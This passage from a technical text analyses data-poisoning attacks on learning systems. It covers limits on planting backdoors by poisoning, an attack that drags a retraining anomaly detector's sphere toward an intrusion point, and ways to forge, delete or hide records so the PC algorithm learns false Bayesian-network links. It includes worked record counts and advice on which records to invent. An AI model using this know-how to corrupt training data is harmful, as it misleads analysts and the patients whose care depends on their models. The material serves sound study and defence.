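Poisoning also has theoretical limits. To plant a backdoor this way, an attacker has to supply examples from which the victim's model can learn to recognise his trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) shows that if no efficient algorithm can learn to recognise the trigger, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it reliably. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned records to plant a trigger that is as hard to recognise as a secure digital signature. This offers little protection to most defenders, because triggers such as a rare word or a small patch in the corner of an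 image are easy to learn. The result also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the model's weights directly.

### A detector that retrains on what it accepts

A learner that sees only one kind of example can be much easier to mislead. Kearns and Li give a family of cases like this one. Patients qualify for a treatment if they have one particular finding out of 11, and the learner has to work out which one from records of patients who qualified. Most of these patients have all 11 findings. A share $\varepsilon$ of them lack one of the ten that don't matter, with each of the ten equally likely to be missing. The adversary adds records of patients who lack the one that does matter. If that finding is missing as often as each of the others, at a rate of about $\varepsilon/10$, the learner can't tell the 11 apart. It can therefore withstand only about a tenth of the contamination it could with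 both kinds of example. A few reliable records of patients who didn't qualify would be enough to identify the right finding.

Anomaly detectors often have to be trained mostly on normal data, because attacks may be rare or new. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues analysed a deliberately simple detector, which draws a sphere of fixed radius around the mean of its training points and treats everything outside as an anomaly. It retrains repeatedly, and as a precaution it adds a new point to its training set only if the current sphere contains it. The attacker has a point outside the sphere, such as a packet that carries an intrusion, and wants to move the sphere far enough to include it.

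His best strategy is to place points at the edge of the sphere, on the line from its centre to his target. The detector accepts them, and when it retrains, its centre moves towards them. The edge is now closer to the target, so he can repeat the trick from there. Suppose that the training set has $M_{i-1}$ points before round $i$ and $M_i$ after it. The centre then moves by $1 - M_{i-1}/M_i$ of a radius. Barreno and colleagues first assume that there are no sound records to hold it back, so it moves a full radius in the first round. After $T$ rounds, the total shift in radii is

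$$D = T - \sum_{i=2}^{T} \frac{M_{i-1}}{M_i}$$

The attacker can't rush, because a single round never moves the centre by more than one radius. He also can't place too many points early on, since they stay in the training set and make the mean harder to move later. For a given total $M$, he gets the largest shift by multiplying the size of the training set by the same factor in every round. Putting equal ratios into the formula and solving for $M$ gives the smallest number of attack points that could produce a shift of $D$ radii:

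$$M \ge \left(\frac{T-1}{T-D}\right)^{T-1}$$

For a shift of three radii in four rounds, the bound is 27 points. The attacker can meet it exactly by bringing his total to 1, 3, 9 and then 27 points, which moves the centre by one radius and then by two-thirds of a radius three times. With ten rounds, the bound falls to about 9.6, but he needs 11 because he can't place fractions of a point. As the number of rounds grows, the bound approaches $e^{D-1}$, which is about 7.4 here.

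The numbers are so small because the detector started with no data. If it has $N$ sound records before the attack, the bound becomes

$$M \ge N\left(e^{D}-1\right)$$

When attack points are added one at a time, the number needed grows exponentially with the distance the attacker wants to move the centre. Each new point moves the centre by one radius divided by the current size of the training set, so adding $M$ attack points to $N$ clean records moves it by roughly $\ln\left((N+M)/N\right)$ radii. With 1,000 clean records, a shift of one radius takes about 1,718 attack points and a shift of three takes about 19,100. An attacker who could add points in only four rounds would need about 2,160 to move the centre by one radius.

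By the time the centre has moved one radius, the attacker has supplied 63% of the training set. This figure cannot be compared directly with Kearns and Li's limit of 2%, which applies to the average error that any learner with fixed answers can guarantee. The sphere's bound gives the amount of data an attacker needs to reach one particular goal against one particular detector. That amount also depends heavily on where the target is. If the target lies only a tenth of a radius outside the sphere, about 105 points are enough, which is less than 10% of the enlarged training set.

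Retraining only on accepted points makes the attack harder. Without this rule, the attacker could move the mean of 1,000 records by three radii with a single point about 3,000 radii away. The rule means he needs thousands of points, but it can't stop him, because the detector accepts every point he places.

The analysis assumes that the attacker knows everything about the detector and that every new point is his. Both assumptions exaggerate his power, since in practice normal traffic would keep pulling the centre back. The analysis also assumes that the detector never discards a record, which favours the defender because the original 1,000 always hold the centre back. Many systems drop old data to keep up with change. If this detector kept only its latest 1,000 records, the attacker could move the centre a full radius each time he replaced them all with points at the edge. A shift of three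 radii would then take at most 3,000 points, rather than 19,100.

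## How a Bayesian network depends on its training data

Bad records can damage a Bayesian network's graph or its probability tables. In the hospital example, they could affect only the tables because the staff had drawn the arrows. When software learns the arrows from the records, bad records can also change which variables appear to affect which.

### The graph and its tables

In an invented example, smoking ($S$) makes bronchitis ($B$) and lung cancer ($C$) more likely, either disease can cause breathlessness ($D$), and doctors often refer breathless patients to a specialist ($R$). The graph has five arrows: $S \to B$, $S \to C$, $B \to D$, $C \to D$ and $D \to R$. The parents of $D$ are the variables with arrows into it, $B$ and $C$, and its descendants are the variables reachable from it by following arrows, in this case only $R$. Following the arrows from any variable never leads back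 to that variable.

Each variable's table has a row for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete patient record:

$$P(S,B,C,D,R) = P(S)\,P(B \mid S)\,P(C \mid S)\,P(D \mid B,C)\,P(R \mid D)$$

The network factorises the joint distribution of its five yes-or-no variables. These have 32 combinations, so a single table would need 31 probabilities (the last follows because they add up to 1). The network needs only 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11 because it leaves out some arrows. Each missing arrow represents an assumption that two variables are independent once certain others are known.

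The way a graph's arrows meet determines which independences it implies. In a serial connection such as $B \to D \to R$, bronchitis and referral are related, but the relationship disappears among patients who are all breathless or all not. In a diverging connection such as $B \leftarrow S \to C$, bronchitis and cancer tend to occur together because smoking causes both, and the relationship disappears among patients with the same smoking status. A converging connection such as $B \to D \leftarrow C$ creates no relationship between the diseases across all patients, but it does create one among breathless patients. A breathless patient without bronchitis is more likely to have cancer than one with it, because something must explain the breathlessness.

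D-separation extends these rules to whole graphs. A set of known variables blocks a path if the path has a serial or diverging connection whose middle variable is in the set, or a converging connection where neither the middle variable nor any of its descendants is in the set. The set d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. Here, smoking d-separates the two diseases, but smoking and breathlessness together do not, because knowing about breathlessness opens the path through $D$.

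Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. As Colombo and Maathuis (2012) explain in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, equivalent graphs have the same links and the same v-structures, which are converging connections whose outer variables are not linked. The example has one v-structure, $B \to D \leftarrow C$. Reversing either $S \to B$ or $S \to C$ alone keeps the same independences, but reversing both would create a second v-structure at $S$, so there are three equivalent graphs. A doctor knows that bronchitis doesn't make people take up smoking, but tests of independence can't distinguish the three graphs, however many records there are.

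### The PC algorithm step by step

PC takes its name from its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts with an undirected line between every pair of variables, removes lines wherever it finds an independence, and then adds arrowheads. If every test gives the right answer, it handles the example as follows:

1. It tests each of the ten pairs for independence with nothing else known. Every pair is related, so all ten lines stay.
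2. It tests each linked pair again among patients who have the same value of one neighbouring variable. The two diseases are independent given smoking, so PC deletes their line and stores $\{S\}$ as their separating set. Referral is independent of smoking and of each disease given breathlessness, so three more lines go.
3. It repeats this with two neighbours at a time. Smoking and breathlessness are independent given both diseases, which removes a fifth line. The five that remain are the right ones.
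4. It looks for v-structures among triples whose outer variables have no line between them. The two diseases both have a line to breathlessness, and $D$ is not in their separating set. If the connection at $D$ were serial or diverging, PC would have needed $D$ to separate them. It therefore draws $B \to D \leftarrow C$.
5. It adds any arrowheads that now follow. The line between breathlessness and referral must point to referral, since the reverse would create another v-structure. Other rules prevent cycles.

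PC leaves $S - B$ and $S - C$ without arrowheads because their directions differ among the equivalent graphs. In steps 2 and 3, it conditions only on variables that still have a line to one of the two variables being tested. *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016) explains that this avoids many tests. The restriction does not change the result if the tests are correct, because the parents of one variable or the other always separate an unlinked pair.

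It is easier to make the PC algorithm delete a true link than keep a false one. A single test that wrongly indicates independence permanently deletes a true link, while a false link remains only if every test that could have removed it indicates dependence.

### What the correctness proof assumes

Colombo and Maathuis restate the theorem that the PC algorithm returns the correct equivalence class if the distribution is faithful to some graph and every answer about conditional independence is correct. Applying the theorem to causes and to real records requires further assumptions. The lecture notes *Constraint-Based Bayesian Network Structure Learning* list similar assumptions and call them all unrealistic.

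Under the Markov condition, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, so every d-separation in the graph corresponds to an independence in the distribution. Faithfulness is the converse, that the distribution has no other independences. Suppose a drug raises the risk of stroke through blood pressure and lowers it by thinning the blood. If the two effects cancel exactly, the drug and stroke look independent, and the PC algorithm deletes a real link. Teh, Sadeghi and Soo (2024), in *A General Framework on Conditions for Constraint-based Causal Learning*, work out the exact conditions under which PC is correct. They argue that going beyond faithfulness requires more, such as background knowledge.

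Exact cancellation may be rare, but near-cancellation and weak effects cause similar problems in a finite sample. According to *The Reduced PC-Algorithm* (2018), the correlations between linked variables must be well away from zero whichever other variables PC conditions on. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (2012) describes a case where PC finds all the right links but can still draw the wrong arrows, however large the sample.

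PC also assumes that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables. The lecture notes give an example with the graph $A \to D \leftarrow B \to E \leftarrow C$, in which $B$ is unrecorded. PC finds a line between $D$ and $E$, and the independences require an arrowhead at both ends of it, which no ordinary graph allows. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) describes a related method called FCI, which drops this assumption but requires more tests.

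At the usual 0.05 significance level, about 1 in 20 tests on independent variables will wrongly show a dependence. A network with 37 variables has 666 pairs, so if they were all independent, the first round of tests would leave about 33 false links. Later rounds may remove some of them. A stricter level leaves fewer false links but deletes more true ones.

The remaining assumption is that the records are independent draws from the distribution of interest. An attacker who adds records can violate this assumption without violating the others. Smoking still causes bronchitis, no variables are hidden, and the statistical tests work correctly, but the data now mix real and invented patients. The tests may therefore correctly detect a link in the mixed data that doesn't exist among real patients.

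### Bad records in the probability tables

To fill in a table, software commonly starts from a prior, which stands for what it assumes before seeing any data. A Beta(1,1) prior has the same effect as one imaginary positive record and one imaginary negative one. If $n$ real records match a row of the table and $y$ of them are positive, the estimate is $(y+1)/(n+2)$. After $k$ false positives it becomes

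$$\frac{y+k+1}{n+k+2}$$

The table shows what five false positives do to a row in which a tenth of the real records are positive.

| Real records in the row | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2/12 = 16.7% | 7/17 = 41.2% |
| 1,000 | 101/1,002 = 10.1% | 106/1,007 = 10.5% |

The damage depends on how many records match the row, and even a large file can have rows that few records match. A variable with six yes-or-no parents has 64 rows in its probability table. If 10,000 records were spread evenly over them, each row would have only about 156, and in practice rare combinations may have a handful.

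Having more records in a row protects its estimate against a fixed number of false records, but not against a fixed rate. If false positives arrive at the same rate for the thousand-record row as for the ten-record one, there will be 500 of them, and the estimate will rise to 601/1,502, or 40%. This estimate is also more misleading than the one from the ten-record row, because an analyst would have less reason to doubt an estimate based on so many records.

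### Bad records in the graph

PC often uses a chi-square test to decide whether two categorical variables are independent. The test compares each observed count with the count to expect if they were, which is the row total times the column total divided by the grand total:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

For two yes-or-no variables and a significance level of 0.05, PC keeps the line if the result exceeds 3.84.

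In a file of 10,000 patients, half are women and 1% have a rare disease, which is equally common in both sexes. The counts match the expected ones exactly, so $\chi^2$ is zero. Someone then adds records of women with the disease. With 21 of them, $\chi^2$ is 3.60 and PC still deletes the line. With 22 it is 3.92, and sex and the disease have a link:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 50 + 22 | 50 | 100 + 22 |
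| No disease | 4,950 | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| Total | 5,000 + 22 | 5,000 | 10,000 + 22 |

Linking two common characteristics takes about nine times as many. If half of the patients live north of a river and half south, with equal numbers of men and women on each side, it takes 202 records of women from the north to bring $\chi^2$ to 3.85:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2,500 + 202 | 2,500 | 5,000 + 202 |
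| South | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 5,000 + 202 | 5,000 | 10,000 + 202 |

The formula divides by the expected count, so a surplus matters more where few records are expected. In the first table, about 61 women would have the disease under independence, and 72 do. That surplus of 11 has about the same effect as a surplus of about 50 in the second table, where the expected number is about 2,652. In the second case, the hospital's outsider would be two records short with his 200, but he could succeed with 198 by adding records of 99 women from the north and 99 men from the south.

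In real samples, independent variables rarely give a $\chi^2$ of exactly zero, so an attacker may need more or fewer records. About one independent pair in 20 exceeds the threshold even without an attack. A false link survives only if it also passes PC's later tests, which condition on other variables.

Deleting a weak true link can be even easier. Suppose all 72 women in the first table were real patients, so that the test's evidence for the link was genuine. Adding one record of a man with the disease would lower $\chi^2$ to 3.54, and PC would delete the link.

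Collecting more data makes a false link more certain if the contamination rate stays the same. Multiplying every count in a table by ten also multiplies $\chi^2$ by ten, while the threshold stays at 3.84. Ten false records of women with the disease among 10,000 sound ones give a $\chi^2$ of 0.90, which is far too small for a link. A hundred among 100,000 give 9.0, and a thousand among a million give 90. The association is equally weak in all three files, but the test measures the evidence that an association exists, and one does exist in the contaminated distribution. An analyst could guard against this by also requiring a minimum strength of association, although that would delete weak true links.

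### Errors without an attacker

Some ordinary faults in data collection have the same effect as an attack, even if every entry is accurate.

Duplicated records make the evidence look stronger than it is. In the lecture notes, the PC algorithm is run on 10,318 records of American high-school seniors. PC deletes the line between two variables if a test of their independence gives a p-value above the significance level, which is set to 0.04. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the variables are independent. PC removes three lines because it finds sex independent of IQ (p = 0.24), of socioeconomic status (p = 0.15), and of college plans given parental encouragement (p = 0.075). According to the notes, the graph means that any influence of sex on college plans passes through the parents.

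If the school system had stored every record twice, each $\chi^2$ would double. The three p-values would fall to just under 0.04, 0.015 and 0.006, so none of these tests would remove its line. A direct link between sex and college plans could then appear, even though the duplicates add no information about any student.

Research on the bootstrap supports this concern. The bootstrap measures uncertainty by drawing new samples from a file with replacement, so some records appear several times and others not at all. Steck and Jaakkola (2003), in *Bias-Corrected Bootstrap and Model Uncertainty*, found that graphs learned from such samples can be severely biased towards too much complexity, because repetition induces spurious dependences. *Simulations evaluating resampling methods for causal discovery* (2019) notes that Steck and Jaakkola derived a correction for a method that searches for the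 graph with the best score, and that the jackknife, which leaves records out instead of repeating them, doesn't have this bias. It also notes that it is unclear whether these results extend to causal discovery. The arithmetic for the students gives a reason to expect errors from PC, but it doesn't measure how often they occur.

Selective collection can create a link between unrelated conditions. Suppose two independent conditions each affect 10% of a town's 10,000 people, and a clinic sees everyone with at least one of them and nobody else. It has 100 patients with both conditions, 900 with only the first and 900 with only the second. Among patients with the first condition, 10% have the second, but all patients without the first have the second, because the clinic sees nobody with neither. Clinic attendance is the middle node of a converging connection, and the data include only people who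 attend, so PC would find a strong link between the conditions that doesn't exist in the town.

Values missing for a reason can do the same. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, smoking and breathlessness are independent and each affects half, so each of the four groups has 250 patients. Nurses always ask breathless patients about smoking, but often don't ask the others unless they smell smoke. The smoking field is therefore blank for 125 of the 250 patients who neither smoke nor have trouble breathing. An analyst who drops the incomplete records finds that 50% of smokers are breathless, compared with 67% of non-smokers. Smoking appears to protect the lungs, with a $\chi^2$ of about 24. Treating "blank" as a third answer doesn't help, because every blank belongs to someone who isn't breathless. If the same number of blanks had occurred at random, the proportions would have stayed about the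 same.

Merging populations hides a common cause. For example, two independent conditions each affect 10% of 1,000 patients at one clinic and 50% of 1,000 at another. In the merged file, 43% of patients with the first condition have the second, compared with 24% of those without it, and $\chi^2$ is about 73. Each clinic's own records would show no link. The problem is easy to fix if the merged file includes the clinic as a variable, because PC can then condition on it and delete the line between the two conditions.

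### Measured effects of noisy data

Constantinou, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested 15 structure-learning algorithms in *Large-scale empirical validation of Bayesian Network structure learning algorithms with noisy data*, the largest test of noisy data among these studies. They generated samples of 100 to 1,000,000 records from six known networks with 8 to 109 variables. They then damaged the records in 15 ways and compared the learned graphs with the true ones. The study produced about 10,000 graphs and took seven months of computing time.

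They used four kinds of damage, alone and in combination. Each value had a 5% or 10% chance of going missing or of changing to a wrong one. In other runs, they merged two of a variable's possible values into one or removed the variable entirely, for about 5% or 10% of the variables. Their main measures of accuracy balanced the true links an algorithm found against the false ones it added, with half credit for a link that pointed the wrong way. The table gives the relative fall in accuracy across all the algorithms.

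| Damage to the data | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Missing values | 13–18% |
| Incorrect values | 18–28% |
| Missing and incorrect values | 26–30% |
| All four kinds | 30–37% |

Tests on clean synthetic data would overstate performance on data with all four kinds of damage by 43% to 59%. However, these results don't show the effect of a 5% contamination rate, which would mean that 5% of whole records were corrupted. With 37 variables and a 5% chance of error in each value, about 85% of the records contain at least one mistake.

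Removing variables did little measured harm, but hidden common causes can still mislead. In those runs, Constantinou and colleagues compared the learned graphs with a version of the true graph that already allowed for the removed variables, and they didn't penalise a link between two effects of the same hidden cause. A manager who took such a link for cause and effect would still be wrong. The study's missing values occurred completely at random, so it doesn't measure the damage done when nurses skip a question for a reason.

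The study tested a version of PC called PC-Stable, which was far from perfect even on clean data. On a 37-variable network for monitoring patients, its F1 score was 0.78 out of 1 with 1,000 clean records and 0.90 with 100,000. F1 combines the share of learned links that are right with the share of true links found. Noise also changed which algorithm did best. Tabu search, which temporarily accepts worse graphs to try to reach better ones, came first on clean data. On noisy data, hill-climbing, the simpler method that Tabu search builds on, scored higher on the two balanced measures. The researchers concluded that noise had led the more thorough search to graphs that fitted the records better but were further from the true graph.

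Beretta, Castelli and colleagues (2018), in *Learning the Structure of Bayesian Networks*, ran 11 methods on 14,400 simulated data sets with error rates of 0%, 10% and 20%. They don't report the effect of the errors separately, but they found that PC tends to miss true links, which is consistent with the way it deletes a link after one test. Both studies used random errors, so neither measures what an attacker could do.

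### From a wrong link to a wrong decision

A false link changes the answer to any query that passes through it. After the attack with 22 records, a network with the link between sex and the rare disease estimates that 59% of patients with the disease are women, though the true share is 50%. The 202 records in the other example also create a link, but they only raise the estimated share of women in the north from 50% to 52%. The presence of a false link is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms predictions.

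When a network is used to decide what to change, the direction of an arrow can matter more than any probability. Suppose that half of all patients smoke, and that 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have bronchitis. A network with an arrow from smoking to bronchitis ($S \to B$) and one with the arrow reversed ($B \to S$) can both reproduce these figures exactly, so they make the same predictions about any patient. But if a campaign persuaded everyone to give up smoking, the first network implies that bronchitis would eventually fall from 20% of patients to 10%, while the second implies that it would stay at 20%. Because only one of the equivalent graphs is right about interventions, Constantinou and colleagues scored algorithms against the true graph instead of its equivalence class, the set of graphs that can represent the same probabilities.

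PC can also turn one wrong test into several wrong arrows, because each step builds on the ones before. Colombo and Maathuis showed how unstable the results can be by running PC on measurements of 5,361 genes in only 63 yeast samples, with the genes in 25 random orders. The order wouldn't matter if every test were right. Each run found about 5,000 links, but only about 1,500 appeared in every run. They then used the graphs to rank the causal effects of genes on one another and checked the rankings against experiments that had disabled individual genes. Some orders gave much better rankings than the one already published, while others did no better than guessing. Their modified version of PC, on which PC-Stable is based, removes the effect of order on the links, but it can't correct wrong test results caused by false records.

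The chest example shows how few records this can take. Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 patients smoke, and that bronchitis and lung cancer are independent among both smokers and non-smokers. Of the non-smokers, 10% have bronchitis and 1% have lung cancer, so five have both. If an attacker adds seven records of non-smokers with both diseases, $\chi^2$ in the test that conditions on smoking rises from zero to 7.6. This is above the threshold of 5.99, so PC keeps the line between bronchitis and cancer.

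Even if every other test still gives the right answer, PC's graph now has no arrows. The two diseases have a line between them, so they no longer form a v-structure with breathlessness. That v-structure was the only source of arrowheads, including the one from breathlessness to referral. Some users complete such a graph by choosing the missing directions at random, as Beretta and colleagues did for their comparison. This can produce an arrow from referral to breathlessness, and a manager who read that arrow as causal might try to relieve breathlessness by refusing referrals.

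## Testing a learned Bayesian network against altered records

The chest example assumed that seven false records would change one of PC's tests and no others. Alsuwat, Alsuwat and colleagues (2018), in *Cyber Attacks Against the PC Learning Algorithm*, dropped that assumption by running the whole algorithm on poisoned data. They used the Chest Clinic network, a standard teaching example with eight yes-or-no variables. As in the chest example, smoking leads to breathlessness through bronchitis and lung cancer. A visit to Asia makes tuberculosis more likely. Tuberculosis and lung cancer both have arrows to a node for "tuberculosis or lung cancer", which has arrows to breathlessness and to an abnormal X-ray.

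They simulated 10,000 patients from this network with Hugin, a commercial program, and ran Hugin's version of the PC algorithm on them at the 0.05 significance level. They then added or modified records until the learned graph changed. By default, the attacker could add at most 500 records, 5% of the original number.

### How few records it took

The attacker has one of two aims. In model invalidation, he wants the learned graph to fall in a different equivalence class, so adding or removing a single link is enough. In a targeted change, he wants one particular graph.

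A year later, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in the Context of Bayesian Networks* (Alsuwat, Alsuwat and colleagues, 2019) repeated the invalidation attacks on 20,000 simulated patients. The table shows how many records each attack required.

| Change to the learned graph | 10,000 patients | 20,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Link smoking to breathlessness | 74 added | 67 added |
| Link smoking to "tuberculosis or cancer" | 40 added | 21 added |
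| Link bronchitis to lung cancer | 13 added | 7 added |
| Link a visit to Asia to "tuberculosis or cancer" | 3 added | 7 added |
| Link tuberculosis to lung cancer | 8 added | 4 added |
| Remove the link between a visit to Asia and tuberculosis | 3 modified | 3 modified |

The link between tuberculosis and lung cancer does extra damage, because it breaks the v-structure at the node where the two diseases meet.

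For the targeted change, the 2018 team wanted a network in which smoking causes breathlessness but not lung cancer. They deleted the link between smoking and cancer by modifying 114 records, then linked smoking to breathlessness by adding 74 new ones. The two steps affected less than 2% of the file. However, the first step requires an attacker who can change existing records, which the hospital's outsider can't do.

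The network's standard probability tables show why changing three records can remove a link. Only 1% of patients have visited Asia, and tuberculosis affects 5% of them and 1% of everyone else. A typical sample of 10,000 patients therefore includes 100 visitors, five of them with tuberculosis, compared with about one if travel and tuberculosis were unrelated. The resulting $\chi^2$ of 15.4 comes almost entirely from those five cases. Changing two of them into patients with neither the visit nor the disease lowers it to 4.1, and changing a third lowers it to 1.1, well below PC's threshold of 3.84.

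With 20,000 typical patients, the same link would take six changes to remove, but the 2019 team needed only three. The numbers of added records needed to create the false links are just as irregular. If two variables are exactly independent, that number should grow with the square root of the file size, or by a factor of about 1.4 here, but it fell for four of the five links. Chance is the likely reason, since an independent pair can start close to the threshold in one sample and far from it in another. Each figure in the table therefore describes one sample, and a tester who wants a typical figure has to repeat the attack on many samples.

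The 2019 team also spread the attacks over time. They started with 12,000 validated records and sent four batches of 2,000, with the false records divided among the batches. The totals were the same as when everything was sent at once. In three of the six attacks, the final batch contained no false records, yet the graph changed only when that batch arrived. A test that examines each batch separately, with a fresh allowance each time, would miss this.

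### Choosing which records to invent

Every false record in these attacks combines chosen values of two variables, and the number of records needed depends heavily on which values are chosen. Linking smoking to breathlessness took 74 records of breathless smokers, 272 of breathless non-smokers, 1,120 of smokers without breathlessness and 1,701 of non-smokers without it. The last two figures exceed the limit of 500, so a tester who had tried only patients without breathlessness would have concluded that the link could not be made within the limit.

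Alsuwat and colleagues advise picking the cell of the two-way table that contributes most to $\chi^2$. In a two-by-two table, this is the cell with the smallest expected count, because the differences between observed and expected counts must cancel within each row and column, and so have the same size in all four cells. The attacker should therefore invent patients who have the rarer value of each variable.

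This rule is only a guide, because PC doesn't decide from the two-way table alone. Smoking and breathlessness are strongly related in the clean data, and PC deletes the line between them only after tests that also take account of other variables, such as bronchitis. The number of records the attacker needs therefore also depends on what he writes in the other fields, and a better choice might bring it below 74. In the group's later journal paper, Alsuwat and colleagues look for the smallest number of changes that would work, which is the number that matters to a defender. An attack that works with 74 records shows only that this minimum is 74 or less.

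### The link-strength measure

Trying every alteration takes a long time, so the 2018 team devised a quick way to rank links. For each value of the first variable, take the $n$ records that have it and count the $y$ of them that have a given value of the second. With a Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) prior, the uncertainty about the corresponding probability follows a Beta($y+\alpha$, $n-y+\beta$) distribution. Its density at its own mean is high when many records pin the probability down and low when few do. The strength of the link is the lowest such density over all combinations of values:

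$$L\_S(X \to Y) = \min_{\text{cells}} f\!\left(\frac{y+\alpha}{n+\alpha+\beta};\; y+\alpha,\; n-y+\beta\right)$$

where $f(x; a, b)$ is the Beta density. If half of 1,000 records are positive, the density at the mean is about 25 under a Beta(1,1) prior. If half of ten records are positive, it is about 2.7. Thin rows are the easiest to change, so the lowest density marks a place where the attacker's work is cheap.

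The link between a visit to Asia and tuberculosis had the lowest value on the measure, and three changes removed it. The measure was less successful with new links. Of five candidates, the link between bronchitis and lung cancer had the highest value, which the team took as a sign that it was the most believable. Creating that link required 13 records, while creating one between tuberculosis and lung cancer, another of the five, required only eight.

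More seriously, the formula doesn't compare the rows with each other. Suppose 5,000 patients have a certain gene and 5,000 don't, and half of each group has asthma. The gene has no effect, and the measured strength is about 56. Now suppose asthma affects half of those without the gene and 90% of those with it. The group without the gene still has the lowest density, so the strength is still about 56, although removing this second link would take thousands of changes. The measure can show where records are sparse but not how much evidence there is for a link, so a tester should also calculate $\chi^2$ and then run PC again to confirm.

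### How far the Chest Clinic results reach

The graph that PC learned from the clean 10,000 records was already in a different equivalence class from the true one. In the true network, bronchitis and the node for "tuberculosis or cancer" both point to breathlessness, forming a v-structure. In the learned graph, the arrow ran from breathlessness to bronchitis, so that v-structure was missing. The team used this learned graph as their starting point, so their counts measure how easily an attacker can change PC's output, which isn't quite the same as how easily he can make a correct model wrong.

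PC makes mistakes on other clean data too. *CasualSynth* (2026) tested PC on ALARM, a simulated 37-variable network for monitoring patients. With 1,000 records, PC added or missed 12 links, and with 10,000 it still got nine wrong. The remaining errors were all in two parts of the network, so a link can stay unreliable even with more data.

Alsuwat and colleagues report no control in which they made the same number of changes at random. When they added 17 records to link tuberculosis and lung cancer, more than twice as many as the link required, they found that PC behaved unstably. Without a control, it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the attacker's skill and how much random changes might also have caused. The evidence also comes from a single small, synthetic network. It shows that attacks can succeed with few altered records, but a hospital can't assume that the number 74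 applies to its own network.

Attacks that change the same number of links can also differ in how much harm they do. In the table above, the attack with 74 records and the attack with three each change one link. The 74 records raise the share of smokers who are breathless from about 55.3% to 55.9%, which would alter few decisions. The three records do more harm because they remove the link between travel and tuberculosis. The network would then give a traveller the same 1% risk of tuberculosis as everybody else, when the true figure is 5%. A clinic that tests for tuberculosis whenever the estimated risk exceeds 3% would no longer treat a visit to Asia as a reason to test.

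### Attacks that use only true records

An attacker may be unable to invent records if sensors or laboratories sign their readings digitally, because a false reading will lack a valid signature. Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Deception by Omission* what the attacker can still do by hiding true values.

In the Chest Clinic network, lung cancer affects 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers. In a file of 10,000 patients, half of them smokers, that is about 500 and 50 cases. Suppose a data provider blanks the smoking and cancer entries of 455 smokers with cancer, leaving every remaining value true and every signature valid. An analyst who drops the incomplete records finds cancer in 45 of 4,545 smokers and 50 of 5,000 non-smokers. Both rates are about 1%, so the data no longer show a link between smoking and cancer.

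Koyuncu and colleagues designed their attack for a more careful analyst, who keeps the incomplete records and looks for the network that makes the remaining values most probable. This analyst assumes that whether a value is missing depends only on values that are still visible. The attacker first picks a false graph, such as the true one with a link removed, and finds the probabilities that make it match the real data as closely as possible. He then hides values at random, with probabilities chosen so that the remaining data look like a sample from the false network. Under the conditions of the researchers' proof, no other network fits the remaining data better, so a more thorough search won't help the analyst. To remove one link between two of eight variables, the attacker never has to hide more than a quarter of all values. The researchers report that the attack also worked on learning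 methods that don't meet its assumptions.

*Exploiting the Data Gap* (2024) extends the idea to analysts who handle missing values in other ways. On real data, including a set of California house prices, hiding fewer than 20% of the values could make a statistically significant variable insignificant. These experiments used regression models rather than graphs, but PC's decisions also depend on significance tests. The paper also stresses that analysts cannot, in general, learn from the data alone why values are missing, which makes this attacker harder to detect.

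Some independence tests stay accurate under difficult patterns of missing data. *PAIR-CI* (2026) tested its method on truly independent variables in six worst-case designs, with 500 records and up to half of the values missing for reasons connected with the values themselves. In five designs, the method wrongly found a dependence at most 1.5% of the time. It failed on the sixth, which had nonlinear relationships, and even a more flexible way of filling in the missing values gave false alarms in 57% to 82% of runs on that design. The experiment measured only false links, whereas Koyuncu's attacker wants to hide a real one.

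An attacker can also copy and delete true records. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) used both to steer a model's posterior, the distribution over its unknown quantities given the data. Their attacker had to specify the whole distribution he wanted. In *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) let the attacker specify a decision instead.

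Their method gives record $X_i$ a weight $w_i$, where 0 deletes it, 1 keeps it and 2 doubles it. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's unknown quantities and $h(\theta)$ for something the attacker cares about, such as the benefit of one treatment over another. The effect of a small change in the weight is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\,\mathbb{E}_w[h(\theta)] = \mathrm{Cov}_w\!\left(h(\theta),\, \log \pi(X_i \mid \theta)\right)$$

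where $\pi(X_i \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the record given $\theta$. If the covariance is positive, copying the record raises the expected value of $h$ and deleting the record lowers it. The attacker can estimate the covariance for every record from samples of the posterior, then delete or copy the most useful ones within his budget.

Deleting records can easily change the estimates in a Bayesian network's tables when a row is based on few records. Suppose a doctor orders a biopsy when the estimated risk is above 10%, and two of the 20 records in the patient's row are positive. With a Beta(1,1) prior, the estimate is 3/22, or 13.6%. Deleting one positive record lowers it to 2/21, or 9.5%, so the patient doesn't get a biopsy, even though the graph hasn't changed. Naveiro and colleagues ran their experiments on regression and hierarchical models, so their results don't show what deletion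 does to a learned graph. They point out that a defender can use the same calculation to find the records on which a decision depends.

### Learners that score whole graphs

PC decides whether to keep each link separately, while score-based learners search for the graph with the best overall score, which typically rewards fit and penalises complexity. Koyuncu and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies of poisoned causal discovery, both attacking PC by adding records. Their attack targets learners that maximise fit, so it covers many score-based methods, but it hides values instead of adding records.

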